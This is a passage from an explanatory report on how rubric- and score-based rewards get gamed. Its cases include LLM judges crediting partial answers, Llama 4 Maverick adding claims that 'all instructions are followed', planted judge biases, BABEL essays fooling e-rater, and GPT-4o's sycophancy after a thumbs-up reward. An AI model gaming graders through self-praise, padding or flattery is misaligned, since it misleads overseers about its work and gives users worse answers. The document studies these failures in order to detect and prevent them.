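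Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit but no member of the panel did. One language model described what had gone wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into the three kinds of error mentioned earlier.

One criterion in their data requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The answers in the table are invented, but each would earn credit from a judge that made the error listed beside it.

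| Error | Share of cases | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." |
| Counts something the answer only implies | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, even though the body makes more red cells." |
| Accepts the right topic without the required claim | 29.4% | "Pregnancy causes major changes in blood volume." |

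The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. The policy produced more of the answers that both judges already tended to pass by mistake, rather than finding new ways to fool them.

Some of these errors are partly due to how the rubric is written. In 32.9 percent of all cases, the criterion combined two or more requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. Giving each requirement its own criterion would make this mistake less likely.

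### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can also gain credit by adding claims that its answer is correct. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this behaviour in Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta was training to follow complicated instructions. The model's answers began to include remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into passing them.

In one example, a teacher asks for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. After nearly every joke, the model adds a note listing the requirements that joke meets, and it then writes that the whole set meets them. Next it revises one joke and prints the full set again. In another example, the user wants a party invitation with exactly five exclamation points, and the model follows the invitation with a count of them and several rewritten versions.

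This kind of gaming doesn't depend on a weighted sum. He et al. gave a reward of 1 when an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so the model couldn't trade points on one criterion for points on another. The false claims worked by changing the judge's verdicts.

In response, the researchers trained the judge on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one against oddities such as lengthy self-evaluation and one requiring the last sentence to be complete. They report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give examples rather than rates as evidence.

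*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports how often two models trained on science rubrics commented on their answers' correctness, structure or compliance with the rubric. The first model was trained to imitate answers that a stronger model had written to satisfy the rubric, and then trained with reinforcement learning. By step 600, a search for key phrases found such comments in 75.2 percent of its answers. When the same judge marked those answers again, with an instruction to give no credit for such comments alone, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

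The second model instead prepared for reinforcement learning by writing its own answers and learning from the stronger model's guidance on them. Only 1.7 percent of its answers contained such comments, and its score fell from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers regraded only the answers with comments, so this score could hardly have changed. The small drop therefore doesn't rule out that the new instruction made the judge stricter in general, which would explain part of the fall in the first model's score. The difference between the two models' comment rates, 75.2 and 1.7 percent, doesn't depend on the regrading. It suggests that a policy's habits before reinforcement learning affect which shortcuts it takes.

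### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which features a judge overrates. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias. They added 0.5 to the judge's score, which runs from 0 to 1, whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a set format, warm good wishes, and self-praise. The bonus acts like an unlisted criterion with a known weight, and the score without it serves as a measure of quality.

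The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two data sets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its score excluding the bonus stalled or fell while its total score kept rising. On HealthBench, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the untrained model and 47.4 percent for a model trained with no bonus.

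In the other two runs, the bonus rewarded good wishes in VerInstruct and the set format in HealthBench. The researchers suspect these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover the bonus in time. Under GRPO, a bonus has no effect if no answer in the group receives it.

Gaming began between step 68 and step 478, and tended to start later when the feature was more common in poor answers than in good ones. Self-praise had the strongest association with poor answers, and models began gaming it after step 450 on both data sets. Good wishes on HealthBench were about equally common in good and poor answers, and models began gaming them at step 68. The pattern is only suggestive because there were six runs, but it fits the effect of correlation on a criterion's influence, since training for quality discourages a feature that appears mostly in poor answers.

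Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus, which amounts to changing a criterion's weight. When they raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, gaming occurred earlier, at step 70 instead of step 133 for the chosen words on HealthBench, and at step 262 instead of step 316 for the set format on VerInstruct.

A bigger bonus didn't make the set format spread faster, though. At every bonus size, its share of answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent. The format was hard for the model. Even when a user asked for it directly, the model produced it correctly only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

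These runs give stronger evidence about cause than the comparisons between judges, because the researchers chose the bias and could measure quality without it. But a bonus worth half the full rubric score is probably larger than most real biases, so gaming may take longer to appear in ordinary training.

### When accurate marking isn't enough

With the strong judge, most of the new credit was for criteria that at least one panel model also accepted. But the panel still rated the answers as worse than before.

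Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the untrained model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The same panel made both sets of comparisons, so a difference between judges can't explain the reversal.

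In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

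Only completeness improved. Each panel model separately gave the trained model a lower overall rating.

The weak judge led to worse results. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6 percent of comparisons without a rubric.

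However, the comparison without rubrics favoured the untrained model's shorter answers. Under its instructions, the panel had to pay special attention to factual correctness and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of the five qualities, conciseness and relevance, also penalise padding. A reader may well share these priorities, but a panel with different instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

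### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from an imbalance in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something held 90.2 percent of the weight, those that check for faults held 8.6 percent, and the rest fitted neither group.

The table shows how much of the available credit the model earned in each category before and after training with the strong judge:

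| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Something the answer must not do | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
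| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All fault criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Satisfaction of the presence criteria rose by 14.9 points, while satisfaction of the fault criteria fell by 2.0 points.

Scores for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, improved most. These points are easy to earn because a model can add a stock disclaimer to almost any medical answer. Disclaimers carried 8.4 percent of the weight but accounted for about 22 percent of the gain in the total score. Specific statements, the most heavily weighted category, accounted for about 46 percent of the gain, close to their share of the weight. The policy therefore didn't neglect them, even though their points were harder to earn.

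The results on HealthBench questions were milder. Completeness rose by 0.84 points, factual correctness fell by 0.42, and the overall rating fell by 0.24. The researchers consider this consistent with HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to faults. But the same policy wrote these answers, and it was trained on the RubricHub rubrics, so HealthBench's rubrics can't have influenced how it wrote. The smaller decline in the ratings made without a rubric must have another cause, perhaps the different questions.

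### Longer answers with more errors

During the medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see what else changed as the answers got longer, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question from eight stages of training, so that differences in question difficulty couldn't distort the results.

When answers to a question met more of the presence criteria, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to the presence criteria (−0.01), so these answers had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

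The fall in factual correctness may reflect longer answers rather than a less knowledgeable model. The panel's scale counted errors regardless of length, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and five or more false claims earning a 1. An answer that tripled in length with the same reliability per claim would therefore get a lower rating. Counting errors this way is reasonable in medicine, where one wrong dose can do harm however many correct statements surround it.

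These correlations don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated across its stages, and the researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced rubrics to test their explanation. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary by chance between runs. The ratings came from language models, which may miss the same flaws as the training judges.

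The reversal may instead come from how the criteria are combined, since changing only that reduced a similar reversal in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026). The reversal also doesn't occur in every subject. In the same experiments, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine and disagreed with each other in science, but both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing.

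### A catalogue of rubric defects

Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, looked for faults in rubrics by reading them, without training any model. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some generated automatically, and revised their list of defects until they found no new ones. The final list has eight. The percentages show how many rubrics of each type had the defect:

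| Defect | Meaning | Written by people | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses vague terms with no objective standard | 53% | 87% |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements together | 26% | 60% |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a fact check without supplying the facts | 42% | 47% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63% | 20% |
| Missing criteria | Has no criterion for an expected requirement | 47% | 37% |
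| Hackable | Allows an easy top score without better quality | 0% | 13% |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 21% | 40% |
| Redundant criteria | Scores the same requirement more than once | 26% | 23% |

Several of these defects, such as bundled requirements and missing criteria, match problems that appear in training. Missing criteria are common in both types of rubric, so having people write the rubrics doesn't eliminate them. The percentages are rough because they correspond to only about 19 rubrics written by people and 30 generated ones.

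The number of defects in a rubric is a poor predictor of whether it will mislead. In two of the collections, Qi and colleagues checked whether a judge using the rubric agreed with human preferences. Rubrics averaged 3.66 defects where the judge disagreed with people and 3.15 where it agreed, and the correlation between defect count and disagreement was only 0.16.

The "hackable" label requires an easy top score, so it also misses cases where a rubric rewards the wrong changes even though a high score is hard to reach. In the medical run with the strong judge, training raised the model's score from 29 percent to only about 43 percent of the available credit, and the panel still judged its answers worse.

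Finding hackable rubrics automatically is also difficult. In the final round of annotation, pairs of experts agreed 93 percent of the time on whether a rubric was hackable. GPT-5.2, given the same definitions, was good at spotting subjective wording but didn't correctly identify any hackable rubrics in a test set of 50.

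## Rewriting drafts to raise a score

Revising a draft, like training a model, can raise a score while making the text worse. A writer who knows how a score works can keep revising until the number is high enough, and writers were doing this long before language models existed. In a well-documented early case, they revised to suit readability formulas, which are weighted sums that estimate how hard a text is to read.

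### What a readability formula rewards

Rudolf Flesch's Reading Ease formula, from 1948, uses only two measurements:

score = 206.835 − 1.015·(words per sentence) − 84.6·(syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, higher scores mean easier text. A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 59.6. Halving the sentence length adds 10.15 points, whether or not the text becomes clearer. In a 100-word passage, that means turning five sentences into ten. To gain the same points by using shorter words, the writer would have to remove 12 of the passage's 150 syllables.

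The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, developed for the US Navy in 1975, uses the same two measurements with different weights and gives the result as a school grade:

grade = 0.39·(words per sentence) + 11.8·(syllables per word) − 15.59

Under the grade formula, splitting each sentence in half lowers the grade from 9.9 to 6.0, as much as removing 33 syllables would. Relative to choosing shorter words, a writer therefore has nearly three times as much incentive to split sentences under the grade formula as under Reading Ease.

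Researchers built these formulas to predict the difficulty of finished texts, but regulators turned them into targets. By 1979, two thirds of the US states that required clear writing in consumer documents specified a readability score, according to *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension* (Duffy and U'Ren, 1982). Military specifications for technical manuals increasingly did the same.

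### Easier scores with little gain in comprehension

Duffy and U'Ren tested whether revising for readability helps readers. They rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test by strict rules. One version replaced uncommon words with words from lists of familiar ones. Another used only simple sentences with at most two phrases each, and a third made both changes.

| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
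|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

Navy recruits then read the passages under four sets of conditions, chosen to give the revisions a good chance of helping. The recruits didn't know the topics and had little motivation, and many were weak readers.

| Reading task | Recruits | Main result |
|---|---|---|
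| Questions shown before the passage and again after it | 230 | Simpler words raised correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3% |
| Questions beside the passage, with little time | 571 | Simpler words raised weak readers' correct answers from 26.0% to 30.7% |
| Filling in every fifth word | 124 | Making both changes raised scores by 1.5 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Questions shown only after reading | 244 | Simpler words raised weak readers' performance by 13 percent |

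Only the last result was large enough to matter in practice, and it applied only to weak readers who had to remember the passage. Simplifying the sentences lowered the grade three times as much as simplifying the words, but it never produced a significant improvement. The formula also ranked the revisions in the wrong order. In the last experiment, weak readers did better with simpler words alone than with both changes, although the version with both had a grade more than four levels lower.

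Duffy and U'Ren simplified the wording of the multiple-choice questions as well as the passages, so easier questions may explain part of the recruits' gain. However, the recruits in the first two experiments had the same easier questions and gained less.

A fifth analysis shows how a formula can predict difficulty and still be a poor target. Among the eight original passages, those graded as easier got more correct answers. The correlation between grade and score was −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the last, though eight passages can give only a rough estimate. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a conscientious writer uses plain words and short sentences but also organises the material well, gives examples and marks the transitions. If so, short sentences accompany these other qualities in finished texts, but only splitting sentences during revision doesn't add them.

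Davison and Kantor (1982) reached a similar view in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts* by comparing adapted texts with their originals. The most successful adaptations came from people who worked as conscientious writers and didn't try to hit a score. Many of their good changes, such as ordering ideas logically or allowing for what the reader already knew, had little to do with what the formulas measure. Davison and Kantor based this on an analysis of texts, and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

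### How automated essay scorers combine features

Automated essay scorers measure many more things than readability formulas do, but some combine them in the same way. The best documented is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed for exams such as the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) lists its features, which include word rarity, word length, sentence variety, organisation, development, and errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. E-rater predicts a score from these features using linear regression, a weighted sum fitted to existing scores.

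E-rater's weights are fitted much as the chemistry exam's weights were recovered, but the assistants marked the exam directly on its criteria, while most of e-rater's features are only signs of what a human reader values. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, reports that it calculates organisation and development from the number of sections in an essay and their average length. It uses rare words as a sign of good word choice. Perelman compares this to judging how well read people are by the shelves in their library, which an interior decorator can fill by the foot.

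The meaning of an essay has little direct influence on such a score. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that content accounted for only 1 to 6 percent of the variance in scores from Criterion, a classroom system based on e-rater. Human raters of GRE essays seem to apply conditional rules instead of adding up features. An essay that makes no sense fails under such a rule even if its grammar is good, whereas in a weighted sum the grammar can compensate.

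### Writers who tried to fool e-rater

In ETS's own test of this weakness, *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts in writing, linguistics and computing wrote essays that they expected e-rater to score too high or too low. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) reports that the experts succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts to get too high a score, but in only 10 of 24 attempts to get too low a score.

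The most effective tricks were crude ones, such as repeating the same paragraphs several times, or repeating one paragraph with a slightly different first sentence. Some writers also used key phrases from the question but agreed with it instead of analysing it. According to the summary in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a statement by NCTE, an American association of English teachers, the essays that e-rater underrated contained subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions. Human readers' scores were within one point of each other for 92 percent of the essays, while e-rater's were within one point of a reader's for 65 percent. The writers set out to cause disagreement, so the 65 percent figure is weak evidence of how well e-rater agrees with readers on ordinary essays.

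ETS responded by adding flags that send essays with repeated passages to human raters. For the GRE, it also began using e-rater only to check a human score. If the two scores agree, the human score stands, and if they differ, a second person reads the essay and the final score comes from the human raters alone. This removes most of the reward for fooling e-rater, because a high machine score can at most prompt another reading.

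The rule also dealt with a problem that didn't depend on deliberate tricks. E-rater gave test takers from mainland China scores more than half a standard deviation higher than human raters did. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, later research into group differences suggested that e-rater was too lenient on some language errors and overvalued long essays. Another possible explanation, from ETS researchers quoted by Perelman, was that coaching schools had students memorise long, well-written passages that were only loosely on topic.

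### Essays generated from nonsense

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay of nonsense that looks grammatical. One of its essays, which claims that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction", received the top score of 6.

Perelman submitted pairs of these essays to a practice site where e-rater marks GRE essays without a human. All 38 scored essays got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords. However, *BABEL Generator*, Perelman's web page about the project, records that the site gave another essay a 0 and warned that it was too long to score accurately.

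Cahill and colleagues, including two ETS researchers, repeated the test with 106,239 generated essays on 100 topics, and most scored 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater, with added measures of coherence and grammaticality, gave many of them lower scores, but scores didn't change on a task that involves summarising two sources.

The regression's weights were fitted to people's essays, in which rarer words usually accompany better writing. BABEL's vocabulary scores barely overlapped with those of real essays. In that range, rarer words no longer indicated better writing, but the weighted sum still gave them a higher score.

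That same abnormality made the essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's features, and it separated 21,851 generated essays from 19,409 real ones without error. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams. Their counts by task add up to 90 flagged essays (the abstract gives 76, the count for one task). Human raters had given all but one of these a score of 1 or less, so the detector did almost no harm to honest writers.

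The detector also did little about the underlying fault, as Perelman points out. Students can't run BABEL in an exam room, but they can memorise long words and pad paragraphs, and the detector looks only for BABEL's output. Cahill and colleagues themselves expect essays that mix nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to catch. They propose measuring how closely an essay's words relate to one another in meaning, which amounts to adding the missing criterion. BABEL essays scored lower than real essays on this measure for every task, but the scores overlapped considerably on the summaries.

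Milder tricks may not raise a score much. Cahill and colleagues describe an ETS experiment in which replacing up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90 percent of the scores unchanged. Perelman answers that 5 percent of a 200-word essay is only ten words. Both results fit a weighted sum, in which a small change to one feature moves the total slightly and large changes to several features move it a lot.

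A language model used as a grader can respond to what the sentences mean, so plain nonsense should be less effective against it. But it also has weaknesses that a regression on word counts doesn't have. A student could easily copy the self-praise that misled the judge of Llama 4 Maverick's answers, whereas e-rater has no feature that rewards self-praise as such.

### Memorised templates

Test takers use a more practical version of the BABEL strategy. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes templates for the Pearson Test of English, which people take for university admission, jobs and residency. A template is a memorised essay with advanced vocabulary, linking phrases and varied sentences, and it has gaps for the topic so that it works for many questions.

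Pearson's detector compares a response with known templates and with the question, and counts the words that match neither. On 106 test responses, it flagged 32 of the 55 that experts had marked as heavily templated and none of the others. The designers preferred missing some cases to penalising an honest writer. People also find the distinction difficult, and two raters who marked 4,000 responses as templated or not agreed on about 77 percent.

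After Pearson released the first detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. The researchers looked at recent responses and social media and found that test takers had switched to new templates rather than given them up. The detection rate jumped after each update to the detector, then fell again as word spread.

More online videos now also tell test takers that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they must address the question, fill its gaps with more than single words and avoid errors in what they add. Samant and colleagues find this encouraging because it means telling people to answer the question in correct English. In terms of the effort models, the detector lowered the return on memorising and so made real writing a better use of preparation time. However, the only evidence is the advice itself, which doesn't establish that test takers' English improved.

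### Following a checker's suggestions

A reviser can make a text worse without trying to fool anybody. *The Effects of Automated Writing Evaluation Technology on Improving Student Writing* (Ernst, 2025) tested EasyBib Plus, a writing tool from the tutoring company Chegg. The tool underlines problems such as vague wording, passive voice, wordiness and grammatical errors, and suggests changes, but it doesn't give the essay a total score.

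Ernst ran editorials from first-year university writing courses through the tool and accepted the suggestions he saw fit to, about 29 per essay. Four experienced writing instructors then read the original and revised versions in random order, without knowing that software was involved, and picked the better one. They chose the revised version in only 24 of 80 pairs.

Two instructors picked the revised essay in 9 of 20 pairs each, which is close to chance, while the other two picked it in 4 and 2. In interviews, the instructors described the differences between the versions as small and mostly in individual sentences. Ernst acknowledges that this makes the strong preference for the originals puzzling.

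The tool predates ChatGPT, and students revising their own essays might have chosen among its suggestions better than a researcher did. Still, the result resembles what happened with readability. Each edit was meant to fix a recognised fault, but writing teachers did not think the essays as a whole got better.

### Models that revise their own drafts

Language models can repeatedly score and revise a draft without a person. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) tested this on essays. One prompt had a model score an essay and give feedback, and another had the same model revise the essay in response. The researchers repeated this cycle and collected human scores for the successive versions. As the revisions continued, the model's scores diverged from the human scores. The size of the gap depended on the size of the model and on whether the scoring and revising roles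 shared the same conversation history.

The human raters and the model used the same criteria, so the gap between their scores points to faulty judging. Finding a missing criterion would take readers who judge the essays without the rubric, as in the tests by Mahmoud and colleagues.

Judging errors are more likely to matter when the same model writes and scores the drafts. If the model overrates a certain kind of sentence, it may both write such sentences and give them high scores. The models in this experiment are now old, and better judges should make fewer errors, but a more capable model could still favour the same kind of sentence when writing and when scoring.

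A simple calculation shows why a loop can help early and do harm later. Suppose that each revision changes an essay's true quality by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's error changes by another random amount, with the same spread and an average of zero, and the loop keeps a revision only if the judge's score rises. If both amounts follow a bell curve, the result depends on what a typical revision does to the essay:

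| Average effect of a revision on quality | Revisions kept | Average rise in score when kept | Average change in quality when kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +1.13 | +0.56 |
| −0.5 | 36% | +0.96 | +0.23 |
| −1.0 | 24% | +0.83 | −0.08 |
| −1.5 | 14% | +0.73 | −0.39 |

A rough draft is easy to improve, so a typical revision does little harm and half of each score gain is real. By the third row, the draft is polished and easy to damage, and the revisions that the judge prefers make it slightly worse on average. The score gains give little warning of this, since they shrink only from 1.13 to 0.83. The rejection rate is a better sign, because the loop now discards three quarters of revisions.

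Newer evidence on repeated revision comes from code, where a program's real performance is easier to check than an essay's quality. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study in which AI agents repeatedly improved a program against a test that was easy to run. The researchers then checked the result under more realistic conditions. On KernelBench, a set of tasks in speeding up code for graphics processors, 73.8 percent of the optimisations improved results on the easy test but not under the realistic conditions. On ALE-Bench, which covers harder problems in algorithm design, the figure was 46.8 percent.

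The method of checking can be applied to prose, but these rates can't, because a program can exploit a test in ways that an essay can't. Zhao and colleagues also evaluated a precaution called retrospection, in which the agent criticises its own work, either at random moments or when the score suddenly jumps. An unusually large gain is worth investigating in an essay too, but a check triggered only by jumps would miss the harmful revisions in the calculation above, which had smaller gains than the useful ones.

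### Improving the prompt instead of the draft

Prompt optimisation applies the same loop to the instructions a model receives. The optimiser runs a prompt on a set of example tasks, a judge scores the answers, and a language model reads the failures and proposes a better prompt. The model that writes the answers doesn't change. Because a revised prompt affects every answer written with it, any habit that wins undeserved points spreads to all of those answers instead of staying in one essay.

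People can at least read a prompt, unlike a trained model's parameters. If the optimiser has added an instruction to end every answer by confirming that it meets the requirements, someone can find that line and delete it.

When there are several criteria, the optimiser has to decide which prompts to keep. Suppose it has tested five on accuracy and concision:

| Instruction in the prompt | Accuracy | Concision |
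|---|---|---|
| A: check every claim | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B: answer in two sentences | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C: give the answer, then the evidence | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| D: no special instruction | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| E: answer in one word | 0.10 | 1.00 |

With a weighted sum, the optimiser keeps whichever prompt has the highest total. If the weights add up to 1, A wins when the weight on accuracy is above two thirds, B wins between one quarter and two thirds, and E wins below one quarter. C is more accurate than B and more concise than A, but at every weighting either A or B beats it by at least 0.02.

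The alternative is to keep every prompt that no other prompt dominates. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B and C both dominate D, so the optimiser drops D and keeps the other four. The prompts it keeps are called the Pareto front. The optimiser then modifies or combines prompts from the front. For example, it might add B's length limit to A's instruction to check claims and get a prompt better than any on the list.

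GEPA, a prompt optimiser released in 2025, applies a related rule to scores on individual examples instead of criteria. It keeps prompts that get the best score on at least one example, removes dominated ones, and chooses among the rest at random, favouring those that are best on more examples. A prompt that solves one difficult example can therefore contribute to later prompts even if its average score is poor.

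Keeping a front only postpones the choice of weights, since somebody eventually has to pick one prompt to use. It also retains prompts that game a single criterion. E gives useless answers, but it stays on the front indefinitely because no prompt is more concise. Any weighted sum that gave accuracy substantial weight would have discarded it.

The Pareto front becomes less selective as criteria are added. If twenty prompts have random, unrelated scores, on average about 3.6 of them are non-dominated with two criteria and 19.7 with ten, so with ten the optimiser keeps almost everything. Real criteria are usually correlated, which makes the front smaller, and merging near-duplicate criteria helps by reducing their number.

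A prompt can also score higher by luck. Suppose that twenty prompts all meet a criterion 70 percent of the time and the optimiser tests each on a different set of twenty examples. The highest-scoring prompt will appear to meet the criterion about 88 percent of the time. Both a weighted sum and a Pareto front would favour that prompt, and a Pareto front repeats the selection for every criterion. Testing the surviving prompts on fresh examples corrects the inflated scores. It doesn't reveal a prompt that exploits the judge, because the judge will make the same mistakes on the new examples.

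## Reward signals that changed how ChatGPT writes

Developers usually train commercial chatbots on several rewards at once, and hundreds of millions of people read the chatbots' output. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which rewards changed ChatGPT's writing in unintended ways. In 2025 the chatbot began to flatter users, and by 2026 it was mentioning goblins.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

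On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

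OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

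*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports a simpler explanation from OpenAI staff, who traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. As Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The company kept it partly for its gains in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, so OpenAI may have used it in some other way for earlier versions.

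### How a new reward weakens an old one

A new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan and the model writes two answers, one frank and one flattering. The primary reward, with a weight of 1, puts the frank answer 2 points ahead. The thumbs reward puts the flattering answer 3 points ahead. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.5, the frank answer still wins by half a point. If it has a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by a point, so training encourages flattery.

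Several changes can also combine to reverse a ranking that none of them would reverse alone. If the thumbs reward and another change each take 1.2 points off the frank answer's 2-point lead, the frank answer is still 0.8 ahead after either change but 0.4 behind after both. This would fit OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial individually.

Adding even an unrelated reward reduces the gain in the primary one, because some drafts are now chosen for their score on the new reward. Picking the best of sixteen drafts on the primary reward alone raises that reward by 1.77 standard deviations, according to the selection formula given earlier. Adding an independent reward with the same weight and spread reduces the gain to 1.25. If the two rewards have a correlation of −0.5, the gain falls to 0.88, half the original 1.77.

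The numbers in these examples are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights. It also hasn't reported what happened to a version trained without the thumbs reward. Its explanation is plausible, but without that comparison nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward rather than the other changes.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The results looked good in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

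The A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the results it examines in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well on that measure, whether or not its answers have improved. A held-out criterion for sycophancy might have revealed the problem, but OpenAI had no such test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

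Before the release, expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. The company released the update anyway because the measurements were favourable. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block a release over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

OpenAI also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That could help if people tire of flattery, but users returned more often to the sycophantic version, which is a reason to doubt it. A company could easily measure long-term satisfaction by whether users come back the next day, though the two aren't the same.

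### A controlled comparison at Meta

Meta has published the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on a reward for pleasing users. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

The new reward came from a model that predicts whether a Meta AI user will respond to a message with a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers then gave each version to real users, with at least a million prompts per version:

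| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Helpfulness fell even though its weight stayed the same, while its share of the total weight dropped from 70 percent to 64 and then 54 percent. In this experiment each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the rewards competed over how the model changed rather than within a single answer. Han and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to a fixed budget for optimisation, much as the effort models would predict. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions.

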